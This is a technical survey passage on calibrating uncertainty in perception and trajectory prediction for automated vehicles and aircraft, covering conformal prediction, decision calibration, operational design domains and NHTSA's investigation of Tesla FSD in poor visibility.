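Küppers tested both kinds of recalibration on street scenes from the Berkeley DeepDrive dataset, using half of its 200 tracking sequences to fit them. His tracker calculates the probability that each tracked object exists by applying the fusion rule to successive images instead of different sensors. It drops a track when this probability falls below 0.3, and the evaluation counts only tracks above 0.5. A Kalman filter estimates each object's position using the measurement variance that the detector predicts for each box.

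The table compares the original tracker with the best adjustment of each kind, judged by tracking accuracy. Tracking accuracy is 100% minus the total number of false tracks, missed objects and mistaken identity changes, as a percentage of all true objects.

| | Original | Scores recalibrated | Position variances recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking accuracy | 36.8% | 47.4% | 37.7% |
| False tracks per image | 3.06 | 1.41 | 3.04 |
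| Missed objects per image | 3.16 | 3.88 | 3.13 |
| Objects tracked for over 80% of their path | 38% | 27% | 39% |

Recalibrating the scores greatly improved accuracy, but the tracker missed 23% more objects. Küppers acknowledges that this may be dangerous and suggests changing the threshold. Because he kept the thresholds at 0.3 and 0.5, lowering overconfident scores had much the same effect as raising them. Raising the thresholds for the original scores might have achieved part of the improvement. A team that recalibrates a detector therefore has to reset every threshold that depends on its scores, based on the relative harm of false tracks and missed objects.

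Better calibration of the position variances didn't reliably improve tracking. One adjustment gave the closest match between how often the predicted regions were supposed to contain the true position and how often they did, but it reduced tracking accuracy to 34.9%. Küppers thinks its narrower regions led the tracker to reject correct matches. He had left the filter's allowance for unpredictable movement unchanged, and suggests adjusting it together with the measurement variance. The detector also made more large errors than expected under the bell-shaped distribution that a Kalman filter assumes, so no single variance fully describes its errors.

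*UTrack* (Solano-Carrillo, Sattler and colleagues, 2024) estimates the measurement variance without training the detector to predict it. A detector usually proposes several overlapping boxes for an object and discards all but the best. Before the extra boxes are discarded, UTrack measures how widely the boxes are spread and gives that variance to the Kalman filter. On DanceTrack, a set of videos of similarly dressed dancers, a combined score for detecting people and keeping their identities rose from 53.8 to 55.8, while processing slowed from about 32 to 27 images a second.

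The original tracker tended to do better in the crowded scenes of another dataset, MOT20. Solano-Carrillo and colleagues suggest that heavy overlap between people may distort the measured spread. The spread also shows only how much the proposed boxes differ from each other, so it can be small even when a reflection shifts all of them by a metre.

Small changes in a box from one image to the next can make a parked car appear to move. Schröder, Marcinkus and Lienkamp (2026), in *Taming Perception Jitter*, trained a lidar detector to predict a variance for each position and used it to recognise this jitter. Their program splits an object's recent positions into two groups and calculates

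*z* = |difference between the average positions| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²),

where σ₁² and σ₂² are the average predicted variances in the two groups. It treats the object as stationary if *z* is below a threshold, initially 1.96. If a box shifts by 0.4 metres and the predicted standard deviation is 0.3 metres in both groups, *z* is 0.94 and the car counts as parked. If the detector wrongly predicts 0.1 metres, *z* is 2.8 and the car seems to be moving.

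The usual formula divides each variance by the number of positions in its group, assuming that the positions' errors are independent. Schröder and colleagues knew that successive errors are correlated, so they counted each group as a single observation, but they still had to tune the threshold by hand.

On the nuScenes dataset, the method did no better than a simple speed threshold for detecting movement. Its average precision for vehicles was 0.94, against 0.95 for the threshold, and both scored 0.98 for pedestrians. On the road, Schröder and colleagues saw far fewer false detections of movement and unnecessary stops with their method, but they could not measure the improvement because they had no record of which objects had really moved. They attribute the difference between the nuScenes and road results to a group of objects in their own recordings that seemed to move but had large predicted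 errors. The nuScenes data contained no such group.

The predicted variances were also less accurate on Schröder and colleagues' own recordings, where the calibration error was 0.138, compared with 0.056 on nuScenes. They had only about 16 minutes of labelled driving to adapt and test the detector, and they had extended its range to 100 metres, which alone raised the error on nuScenes to 0.102. On their own data, the predicted variances were consistently too low for sideways errors and tended to be too high for errors along the direction of travel. Multiplying all the variances by one number would correct one problem but worsen the other. Variances that are too low make parked cars seem to move, while variances that are too high can make the program set a moving car's speed to zero. The researchers did not see this second error on their drives, but they plan to improve the calibration once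 they have more data.

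## Checking the uncertainty that planners rely on

In many automated cars, the planner relies on a *trajectory predictor*, a model that predicts where other road users will be over the next few seconds. For each moment ahead, the predictor often gives a most likely position and a *covariance*, which describes how far the true position may be from the predicted one in each direction. The planner uses the covariance to draw a *keep-out region* that the car must not enter. If the covariance is too small, the region leaves out places where the other road user may well be.

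### From a covariance to a keep-out region

Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, describe one way to draw the region. Let *μ* be the predicted position of another vehicle and *Σ* the covariance. If the errors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and *Σ* is correct, the ellipse of positions *y* with

(*y* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*y* − *μ*) ≤ 5.99

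contains the vehicle's centre with probability 95%. The planner enlarges this ellipse to allow for the length and width of both vehicles, then keeps the centre of its own car outside it.

Suppose the error has the same standard deviation *σ* in every direction. The ellipse is then a circle, and the true position is within a distance *r* of the prediction with probability

1 − exp(−*r*²/2*σ*²).

The 95% circle has radius 2.45*σ*. If the predictor reports half the true standard deviation, the planner draws a circle of radius 1.22*σ*, which contains the other road user about 53% of the time.

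A car at the edge of the region has a collision risk well below 47%, because most positions outside the circle are nowhere near the car. A collision requires the other vehicle to be beyond the circle's edge in the car's direction, which has a probability of at most 0.7% with the correct covariance but up to 11% with the halved standard deviation. With the correct covariance, a planner set to allow a 5% risk therefore allows at most 0.7%. This suggests that the region is larger than necessary, although Shah and colleagues call it the smallest that guarantees the chosen probability. The 0.7% limit applies to one vehicle at one moment, so the risk over a whole drive is higher.

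### Collisions before and after retraining

In *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026) tested whether better-calibrated covariances reduce collisions. They trained four pedestrian predictors in two ways. The usual training rewards a high predicted probability at the true position, while theirs rewards accurate predicted positions and regions that contain the expected share of true positions. They then simulated a robot crossing recorded crowds, which could not respond to the robot.

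On the ETH recordings, the newest predictor, DSTIGCN, had an average position error of 1.14 metres with the usual training and 3.25 metres with the new training. But regions that should have contained 99% of true positions contained only 62% with the usual training and 95% with the new. The robot collided with a pedestrian in 20% of scenarios with the usual training and 9% with the new. A team that chose between the two versions by position error would have picked the one with more collisions. However, the robot travelled 30% further and took about twice as long with the new training.

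The other results were mixed. The table shows the percentage of scenarios with a collision, first with the usual training and then with the new training.

| Predictor | ETH (44 scenarios) | HOTEL (64) | UNIV (52) | ZARA (108) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLSTM | 16 → 9 | 9 → 11 | 17 → 10 | 18 → 11 |
| SLSTM | 9 → 16 | 5 → 9 | 15 → 13 | 16 → 12 |
| Social-STGCNN | 5 → 7 | 20 → 14 | 29 → 15 | 22 → 20 |
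| DSTIGCN | 20 → 9 | 6 → 9 | 23 → 21 | 15 → 15 |

Collisions fell in ten of the 16 comparisons, rose in five and stayed the same in one. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues suggest that calibration has to improve substantially before planning does. That explanation fits the results for SLSTM on ETH, where calibration barely changed, and Social-STGCNN on ETH, where it got worse. It fits VLSTM on HOTEL less well, because calibration error fell by about a third there while collisions rose slightly.

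Many of these differences involve only a few scenarios. The drop from 20% to 9% is from nine collisions to four, and the 44 ETH scenarios come from just 11 short clips, each with four routes for the robot. The new training also changed the predicted positions, not just the covariances. Enlarging the original predictor's covariances without retraining it would have shown more directly whether the small regions caused the collisions.

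### A difference that calibration error doesn't explain

Shah and colleagues compared two predictors on nuPlan, a driving benchmark, in simulations where other vehicles react to the car. Trajectron++ and HAICU have nearly the same design, but HAICU can also use the probabilities that an object is a car, a pedestrian or something else. The nuPlan data don't include these probabilities, so HAICU ran without them. A third, much simpler predictor predicted that every vehicle would keep its current velocity, with a standard deviation of 14 centimetres however far ahead the prediction was.

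| Predicting 8 seconds ahead | HAICU | Trajectron++ | Constant velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score (higher is better) | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Position error, best of five predictions | 5.70 m | 4.71 m | 3.87 m |
| Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 1.95 | 3.29 | 1,720 |
| Entropy | 2.74 | 4.61 | −1.07 |

HAICU's better driving has been attributed to better calibration, but expected calibration error was the same for both learned predictors. At the 3-second horizon, HAICU had the worse calibration error (0.19 against 0.17) but the better driving score (0.72 against 0.64). The argument for calibration therefore relies on likelihood and entropy.

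Neither likelihood nor entropy measures calibration alone. Likelihood improves when predictions are more accurate, better calibrated or, if they are right, narrower. The three predictors also rank differently by likelihood than by driving score, since the constant-velocity predictor had by far the worst likelihood but the second-best driving score. Entropy measures only how spread out a prediction is, regardless of what happens. Trajectron++'s entropy was 1.87 higher than HAICU's, which means its ellipses typically had about 6.5 times the area. Larger keep-out regions could explain why the car made less progress with Trajectron++.

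A second experiment tested the effect of covariance size by multiplying every covariance by a constant before passing it to the planner. HAICU scored highest, at 0.77, with one third of its original covariance, compared with 0.73 unscaled and 0.64 at five times the original. Shah and colleagues conclude that HAICU was over-cautious, but the planner's unnecessarily large keep-out regions could also explain the result. The difference between 0.77 and 0.73 is within the margin of error, and unscaled HAICU had scored 0.79 in the main comparison.

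Trajectron++ never scored above 0.58, even when its covariance was reduced to a quarter of the original, so the size of its regions can't explain most of the difference. The regions may have been in the wrong places. In one scene, Trajectron++ failed to predict that a vehicle behind the car might turn right, while HAICU gave that turn an increasing probability. A team would need to count such missed manoeuvres across many scenes to know whether they explain the result.

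The amount of miscalibration a system can tolerate also depends on the consumer. Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, treat calibration as something the consumer assumes and the model must guarantee. They divide possible calibration errors into ranges and require that

Σ P(failure | range) × P(range) < *α*,

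where the sum covers all the ranges and *α* is the acceptable probability of failure. For example, if the system fails in 1% of well-calibrated cases and 10% of badly calibrated ones, and may fail in 2% overall, at most 11% of cases may be badly calibrated. Deglurkar and colleagues estimated the failure probabilities for three trackers in a Boeing system that warns pilots of vehicles on a runway. The two that used past data to interpret the detector's scores tolerated more miscalibration than the one that treated each score as a probability.

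### Planners select favourable errors

A planner often compares many possible paths and chooses the one with the lowest estimated cost. Suppose ten paths all have a true cost of 5, and each estimate has an independent Gaussian error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the lowest of the ten averages about 3.5. The chosen path therefore looks about 1.5 standard deviations better than it is, on average, because the planner picks the path with the most favourable error.

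This can defeat a safety check. If the car must stop unless it finds a path with an estimated cost below 4, each of these ten paths has a 16% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 82%.

Decision analysts call this effect the *optimizer's curse*. It weakens when one option is clearly better than the others. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three options with independent errors. The chosen option looks 0.85 standard deviations better than it is when all three are equal, 0.54 when their true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.21 when they are two apart. A simulation error had led them to publish 0.22 and 0.05 for the last two cases, so the effect weakens more slowly than they first reported.

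Errors in a planner's cost estimates are rarely independent. If the predictor places a pedestrian a metre too far left, the costs of all the paths near that pedestrian change together. This reduces the effect of selection. But a planner may compare far more than ten paths. With 1,000 equal options and independent errors, the winner would look 3.2 standard deviations better than it is.

The usual remedy is hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which the statistics blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) also describes. It moves each estimate towards the average of all the options, and moves noisy estimates further. If the true costs vary as much as the errors do, each estimate moves halfway. The team needs to know how large the errors are, so the remedy itself depends on well-calibrated uncertainty.

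### Calibration for the decisions that follow

A predictor can be calibrated over all cases but overconfident in the cases where the planner goes ahead, because the planner uses the predictions to select those cases. Suppose a self-driving car keeps its speed whenever the predicted probability that a pedestrian will cross is below 2%. Over 10,000 such encounters, the predictions average 1%, so the team expects 100 pedestrians to cross. If 300 do, keeping speed is three times as risky as the team thought. A test over all encounters could miss this if the predictor overestimates the risk in encounters where the car brakes.

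Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, define *decision calibration* to rule this out. A consumer has a loss function *ℓ*, which gives the cost of each action under each outcome, and a decision rule *δ*, which chooses an action from the predicted probabilities *p̂*. A predictor is decision calibrated for a group of consumers if, for every loss function and decision rule in the group,

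E[*ℓ*(*Ŷ*, *δ*(*p̂*))] = E[*ℓ*(*Y*, *δ*(*p̂*))],

where *Ŷ* is an outcome drawn from the predicted probabilities and *Y* is the real outcome. The left side is the average loss a consumer can calculate in advance, and the right side is the average loss it will actually incur.

When predictions meet this definition, consumers can estimate their average losses correctly, and they can't do better by switching to a rule designed for another loss function in the group. Ordinary calibration of the top score ensures both only when the consumer either accepts the most likely class or declines to answer, and every wrong class incurs the same loss.

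Calibrating every combination of class probabilities would protect all consumers, but the data needed can grow exponentially with the number of classes. Zhao and colleagues show that far less data is enough if consumers choose among a limited number of actions. For each action, their test compares the average predicted probabilities with the actual outcomes in the cases where the consumer chose that action.

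One test of this method used a model that classifies skin lesions into seven types for a hospital that must decide whether to treat. Before recalibration, the hospital's actual loss was generally much greater than the loss it would have predicted. Afterwards, the two nearly matched. The method also helped when classifying everyday images into 1,000 classes, but less.

The guarantee is an average over a population, so the hospital can't promise an individual patient a low expected loss. It also covers only decision rules that use the predicted probabilities and nothing else. A car's planner also uses the car's speed and the space around it, so a team would have to repeat the test for fast and slow driving, wide and narrow roads, and other conditions that affect the planner's choice.

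Later research has changed what forecasters guarantee. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration can require too much computation and proposes alternatives. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (2024) covers a fixed list of loss functions and checks the cases in which each action looks best. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (2025) prioritizes reliable estimates of the consumer's results over a guarantee of the best decision. Reliable estimates may be more useful for a car, because they let the planner stop when even its best path is dangerous.

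### What conformal prediction guarantees

*Conformal prediction* sets the size of a region from past errors, without assuming that they are Gaussian or that the predictor's covariances are correct. Suppose a team has 99 recorded encounters with pedestrians that it did not use for training. For each encounter, it measures the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions at any moment. It then takes the 95th smallest of the 99 distances, say 1.4 metres. In a new encounter, the pedestrian will stay within 1.4 metres of the predicted path with probability at least 95%, so the planner adds 1.4 metres to its safety margin.

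If the new encounter is of the same kind as the old ones, its distance is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks in the combined list, and it is within the limit if its rank is one of the lowest 95. The formal condition is *exchangeability*, which means every ordering of the old and new encounters is equally likely. In general, with *N* encounters and an allowed failure rate *α*, the team takes the distance with rank (*N* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. With fewer than 19 encounters, the method can't give a finite 95% limit.

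The 95% is an average over all the sets of encounters the team might have recorded. About 1 in 20 sets of 99 encounters would give a limit that covers fewer than 91% of new encounters. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues also object that conformal prediction needs extra data and doesn't improve the predictor. A poor predictor gets a large region, which may leave the car no way through.

The guarantee also holds only on average across situations. Marques and Berenson (2026), in *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, simulated a robot that had to predict its own next position and velocity on normal and slippery ground. After a single correction with a 90% target, the predicted regions contained the robot's actual next state in 100% of cases on normal ground, where they were 40 to 53 times larger than necessary, but in only 62% to 72% of cases on slippery ground.

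With limited data, no method can guarantee coverage for every individual input unless its regions are too large to be useful. Marques and Berenson divided the cases into groups according to the robot's speed, its action and what its camera showed, and calibrated each group separately. Using data only from other maps, the resulting regions covered 91% to 94% of cases on slippery ground. The data still had to include slippery ground, and the guarantee applied to one step at a time, not a whole path.

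### When the plan changes the data

Recorded encounters show how pedestrians responded to the car that made the recording. If a new planner drives faster or leaves less room, pedestrians may behave differently, and the prediction errors measured on the recordings would then no longer represent the new ones. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes this circular dependence. The size of the uncertainty region determines the car's plan, the plan influences the pedestrian, and the pedestrian's behaviour determines how large the region should have been.

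One proposal is to change the plan in stages. The car starts with a region large enough to be safe, such as 2 metres around a pedestrian's predicted path, and the team records how pedestrians respond. Suppose the recordings give a limit of 1.2 metres on how far pedestrians stray from the predicted path, and the next plan could shift a pedestrian's path by at most 0.3 metres. The next region must extend at least 1.5 metres around the predicted path. The guarantee holds at every stage, but only if the team knows a safe starting size and a limit on how strongly pedestrians react to changes in the plan. The limit on reactions may be hard to find for a pedestrian at the kerb, who might wait or step out in response to a small change in the car's speed.

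*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) recalibrates repeatedly until the region stops changing. It proves that this process settles if each change in the safety margin causes a smaller change in the next one. For example, an extra 10 centimetres of margin might change other road users' behaviour enough to alter the next margin by 5 centimetres, and the one after that by 2.5. In simulations with two or three interacting agents, the method improved success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods. Its guarantee applies only to the final region, so the car drives without that guarantee during the earlier rounds.

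Behaviour can also change for reasons unrelated to the car. *When Environments Shift* (2026) addresses changes in traffic density, visibility and social norms between calibration and use. A team can check for both kinds of change by measuring how often the regions contain the true path while the new planner drives, with separate results for each main action and condition.

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes between methods that guarantee coverage after every change of plan, methods that guarantee it only once the process has settled, and methods that guarantee it only as a long-run average. The long-run guarantee is the weakest for a planner, because a 95% average over a month could still allow the regions to miss every pedestrian on one rainy evening.

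## Stating and checking the conditions in which the model works

A guarantee that holds on average can still fail every time it rains, so a team also has to state the conditions in which each guarantee holds. Car engineers state these conditions in a standard document, the operational design domain (ODD). SAE J3016, which defines levels of driving automation, describes the ODD as the conditions in which a driving automation system or one of its features is "specifically designed to function". These can include limits on weather, place, time of day, traffic and type of road.

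Other standards cover how to write the list. According to a concept paper from ASAM, which develops technical standards for the car industry, the British specification PAS 1883 provides a taxonomy of attributes, and ISO 34503 uses it in a format for defining ODDs. The attributes fall into three groups: scenery (such as road type), environmental conditions (such as rain) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic).

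The ODD for the hypothetical car might be "urban roads up to 50 km/h, day or night, up to moderate rain". The planner's programmers see that this includes moderate rain at night, so they write no code to handle the detector failing in those conditions. But J3016 defines an ODD by what the designers intended for the whole feature, so the ODD doesn't establish that the detector meets its own requirement everywhere in the domain.

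The attributes also describe a network's abilities poorly. People choose attributes that a driver or a road authority would recognise, while a network tends to do well on images that resemble its training images. If those images showed rain only by day and night only on dry roads, they would include both attributes but not wet roads reflecting headlights.

The 2024 concept paper on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses "operational domain" for the conditions in which the whole system works and "operational design domain" (ODD) for those in which the learned part works. The ODD includes how often different values of each parameter occur and how the parameters depend on each other. Drafts of a joint aviation standard, SAE ARP6983 and EUROCAE ED-324, also give the learned part its own domain. A reviewer can then compare the two domains and ask what happens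 in conditions that only the system's domain includes. "ODD" refers to the model's conditions in aviation but to the whole driving feature's conditions in the automotive industry, so a supplier to both has to keep track of which meaning applies.

### One network in bright and dark light

A single attribute of the input can greatly affect a model's accuracy. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided a set of images for TaxiNet, the taxiway network described earlier, into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet classified the aircraft's heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones.

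The table covers four of TaxiNet's 15 possible estimates and shows how often it gave each one. "Centred" means the aircraft is within 1.6 metres of the centre line, and "left" means it is 1.6 to 4.8 metres to the left of it. "Straight" means it points within about 11.7 degrees of the taxiway's direction. A and B are the two sides to which it can be turned further than that.

| True state | Light | Centred, straight | Centred, turned to A | Centred, turned to B | Left, straight |
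|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred, straight | Bright | 964 | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| | Dark | 499 | 621 | 14 | 13 |
| Centred, turned to A | Bright | 4 | 233 | 0 | 2 |
| | Dark | 1 | 473 | 0 | 3 |
| Centred, turned to B | Bright | 3 | 1 | 258 | 0 |
| | Dark | 188 | 23 | 84 | 0 |
| Left, straight | Bright | 45 | 39 | 3 | 475 |
| | Dark | 203 | 765 | 1 | 125 |

In bright light, most estimates are correct. When the aircraft is centred and straight, the heading errors are fairly balanced, with 44 towards A and 30 towards B. In the dark, the same position gives 621 errors towards A and 14 towards B. The other rows show the same shift. In the dark, TaxiNet usually estimates that an aircraft turned to B is straight, and that a straight aircraft on the left is centred and turned to A. It is reliable in the dark only when the aircraft is turned to A, where it is slightly more accurate than in bright light.

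Errors like these can compound. A controller that receives "turned to A" would normally steer towards B. If the aircraft was straight, it starts to turn towards B. Once it has turned far enough, TaxiNet will probably report it as straight, so the controller won't correct it and the aircraft will drift off the centre line. Averaging successive estimates reduces random errors but would not remove this error.

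### Combining guarantees across conditions

To find out what these errors do to the aircraft, Watson and colleagues define a *scenario* as one lighting condition that lasts for 20 time steps. An error again means straying more than 8 metres from the centre line or 35 degrees off course. For each starting state, they calculate the probability *b* of an error during the scenario and the probabilities *A* of finishing in each safe state. The error probabilities for one scenario followed by another are then

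*b*₁ + *A*₁*b*₂.

Suppose a system has two safe states, and a scenario has a 20% chance of ending in an error if it starts in the first state and a 10% chance if it starts in the second. A scenario that starts in the first state also has a 60% chance of finishing there and a 20% chance of finishing in the second. If the system starts in the first state and runs two scenarios in a row, its probability of an error is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 34%.

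The table gives the worst-case results for TaxiNet over two scenarios. The aircraft starts as described with at least 90% probability, and otherwise it may start in any safe state.

| Light | Starts centred and straight | Starts within 4.8 m of centre, any heading | Starts far right, any heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 9.9% | 21.5% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 37.1% | 45.2% |
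| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 57.0% | 45.5% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 69.4% | 61.3% |
| Random at every step | 30.7% | 46.2% | 39.9% |

The last row comes from the older approach, which combines all the images into one set of error rates. It gives an error probability of about 31% for an aircraft that starts centred and straight. That is ten times the correct figure for an aircraft that taxis only in bright light, and little more than half the correct figure for one that taxis only in the dark. Separate figures would let an operator restrict the system to bright light. The error probability is higher when the aircraft starts in the dark than when it ends in the dark, perhaps because starting in bright light gives the controller time to centre the aircraft.

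Operators can't always predict how the light will change, so Watson and colleagues also prove a rule for any order of scenarios. It requires a condition *φ* on the probabilities of the starting states. If *φ* holds at the start of a scenario, the probability of an error must be at most *ε*, and *φ* must hold again at the end if no error has occurred. Each scenario thus guarantees what the next one assumes. After *k* scenarios, the probability of an error is at most

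1 − (1 − *ε*)^*k*.

For bright light alone, they found a suitable condition with *ε* = 0.01, so the probability of an error over ten scenarios is at most 9.6%. For any mixture of bright and dark, *ε* is 0.306, and the upper limit on the probability of an error reaches 84% after only five scenarios. The rule overestimates the risk, but a limit that high can't support a safety argument.

Watson and colleagues warn against taking the probabilities literally, because the model is highly simplified. It assumes that the estimates depend only on the light and on which of the 15 states the aircraft is in. A shadow that causes the same error in several successive images would break this assumption. Someone also has to choose the conditions in advance, and dusk fits neither of the two chosen here. Conditions other than weather and light can matter too, such as the direction of a bend. In a second example,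 a simulated racing car had a worst-case failure probability of 7% over four right-hand bends and 34% over four left-hand ones.

### Working back from a stable landing

Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, search for the acceptable conditions instead of choosing them in advance. Their example is a simulated aircraft that lands using a camera. A network finds key points on the runway in each image, and software calculates the aircraft's position from them. The aircraft starts 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point at a height of 120 metres, and should settle to within 3.6 metres of a 3-degree descent path.

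The proof uses a *Lyapunov function*, *V*, which measures how far the aircraft is from the correct position and orientation. If *V* falls fast enough whenever the aircraft is outside the target region, the aircraft must eventually reach that region. The earlier perception contract for lane keeping only kept the car from straying too far, but this one also requires the aircraft to converge on its path.

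A *Lyapunov perception contract* gives a range of permitted position estimates for each true state. It has to satisfy two conditions. The network's estimate must be within the range in every environment the contract covers, and *V* must fall for every estimate in the range. A wider range makes the first condition easier to satisfy but the second harder. Bad light increases the errors and so widens the range, which is why the method removes conditions until *V* always falls:

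1. Sample aircraft states and environmental conditions, and run the network on the resulting images.
2. Fit a range of estimates around the typical estimate for each state, wide enough to contain a chosen share of the samples.
3. Divide the possible states into small cells and calculate an upper limit on the rate at which *V* changes in each.
4. If *V* falls in every cell outside the target region, stop. The remaining conditions are the ODD.
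5. Otherwise, shrink the conditions towards a nominal case, such as normal light and no snow, and start again.

Li, Ji and colleagues tested this method on simulated images with varying ambient light and sun angle, and on Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with varying light and snow. In both cases, the method found a contract and a set of conditions in which they could show the landing system was stable. These conditions formed irregular shapes, so a separate minimum and maximum for each attribute would not describe them.

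*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) explains one such shape. It applies an earlier version of the method to a similar landing system, which had to stay within a series of shrinking boxes on its way to the runway. The nominal case had an ambient light level of 1.0 and a sun angle of 0. With the sun at 0.25 to 0.4 radians (about 14 to 23 degrees) from the runway, the system performed badly at light levels of 0.95 to 1.1 because glare hid the key points, but it worked at levels of 0.4 to 0.6, where the sun made up for the weak ambient light. Separate limits on light and sun angle that allowed both the nominal case and these dimmer conditions would also allow conditions that caused glare.

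All 30 simulated landings in the accepted conditions met the safety requirement, while 8 of 10 in the rejected conditions violated it. Results were similar for a second system, a drone flying through a series of gates. It had no violations in 20 flights inside the accepted conditions and 19 violations in 20 flights outside them.

The proofs in both papers require every estimate to be within the permitted range, but the data can only show that most are. The target in the 2023 landing study was 90%, which takes about 34,500 images to establish with 99.9% confidence and a one-point margin. Li, Yang and colleagues used 40,000 images and found that 92.4% of the estimates were within the permitted range. The share varied between lighting conditions, so the exceptions may be concentrated in a few of them. One of the 30 landings left the region calculated in the proof but remained safe. The confidence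 level applies only if the aircraft meets the same mix of states and conditions as the sample, so a new airport needs its own check.

### Turning attributes into tests

To rewrite its ODD, the hypothetical team should first replace each word that describes a condition with something a sensor can measure. Fog becomes the greatest distance at which the camera can still distinguish a standard target, darkness becomes the light level at the road surface, and glare becomes the sun's brightness and its angle to the camera.

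The limits should follow from the detector's requirement. For example, the fog limit is the densest fog in which the detector still finds pedestrians 23 to 29 metres ahead reliably enough to meet its 0.01% limit, regardless of how a weather forecast would classify that fog.

Tests should concentrate on these limits and on combinations of attributes. Five attributes with four levels each give 1,024 combinations, but 16 well-chosen tests can include every pair of levels. Covering pairs is a good start because many failures, including the glare in the landing study, involve only two attributes. Evenly spaced levels can still miss a failure. Four light levels spaced evenly across that study's range would be 0.2, 0.53, 0.87 and 1.2, all outside the band from 0.95 to 1.1 where glare caused trouble. Adding random values between the levels makes such a gap less likely.

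Each combination also needs the roughly 30,000 failure-free encounters calculated earlier, or about 480,000 for all 16. Most of these will have to be simulated, with enough real drives to check that the model makes similar errors on simulated and real images.

The team must also decide what the detector outputs when conditions are outside the domain. It can't output an empty list, because the planner treats road with no tracked object on it as free. The detector should send a separate status with every list, such as "valid", "reduced range" or "unusable", and the planner needs a response to each. For example, if the detector is reliable only to 15 metres in dense fog, the car must travel at about 32 km/h or less to be able to stop within that distance, based on the braking figures used earlier, including 0.4 seconds to collect five images. If the status is "unusable", the car has to stop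 or hand over to a driver, and the warning must come early enough for either.

### Detecting that the car has left the domain

Sensors can measure some conditions directly. A light sensor detects darkness, and a clock and a map are enough to calculate the sun's angle. But this works only for attributes on the list, which may not include a smear on the lens.

An *out-of-distribution detector* is meant to catch the rest. It calculates how much an image, or the network's internal response to it, differs from the training data, and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold. But a model can be right about an unfamiliar image. SMIRK's anomaly detector, for example, rejected thousands of correctly detected pedestrians. Models can also make errors in familiar scenes. The pedestrian detector that Bennaceur and colleagues tested missed children, and a child on an ordinary street might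 not make an image look unusual.

When a condition is rare, most alarms can also be false, even if the detector is accurate. Suppose one image in 1,000 shows dangerous fog, and the detector raises an alarm for 95% of those images and 1% of all others. Out of 100,000 images, it raises 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones. At ten images a second, that is a false alarm about every ten seconds. The team could raise the threshold, but the detector would then miss more fog. They could also wait for several alarms in a row, but this would delay the warning. Waiting would also remove fewer false alarms than they might expect, because false alarms, like misses, tend to occur in consecutive images.

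### The US investigation of Tesla's driver assistance

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), detects when visibility is too poor for its cameras. FSD requires a driver to supervise it. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and added software to detect degraded camera performance. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four crashes.

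NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) closed that stage on 18 March 2026 and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. In other crashes NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began updating the degradation software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

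Nine crashes don't give a failure rate, and NHTSA thinks limitations in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. It moved the case to an engineering analysis, which covers 3.2 million vehicles and is required before the agency can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*).

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July, could serve as a checklist for anyone reviewing an operational design domain (ODD). It defines reduced visibility as anything in the air or any light source that the car can't clear and that stops the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Rain and darkness may not qualify, because wipers and headlights can deal with them. NHTSA asks for the maximum detection distance in fog, smoke and glare, and for the conditions that the system cannot recognise at all. It also asks how long the system takes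 to recognise an obscurity after it first comes into view, and how long after recognition the alert and disengagement occur.

Several of NHTSA's questions concern the trade-off between missed conditions and false alarms. The agency asks for the degradation software's thresholds and its counts of correct and incorrect detections. It asks what Tesla changed to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in reduced visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real hazards. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

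Tesla must also say whether certain public statements match what the system can do. In one of them, Elon Musk replied "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who takes this as the ODD has no reason to expect the system to fail in fog.

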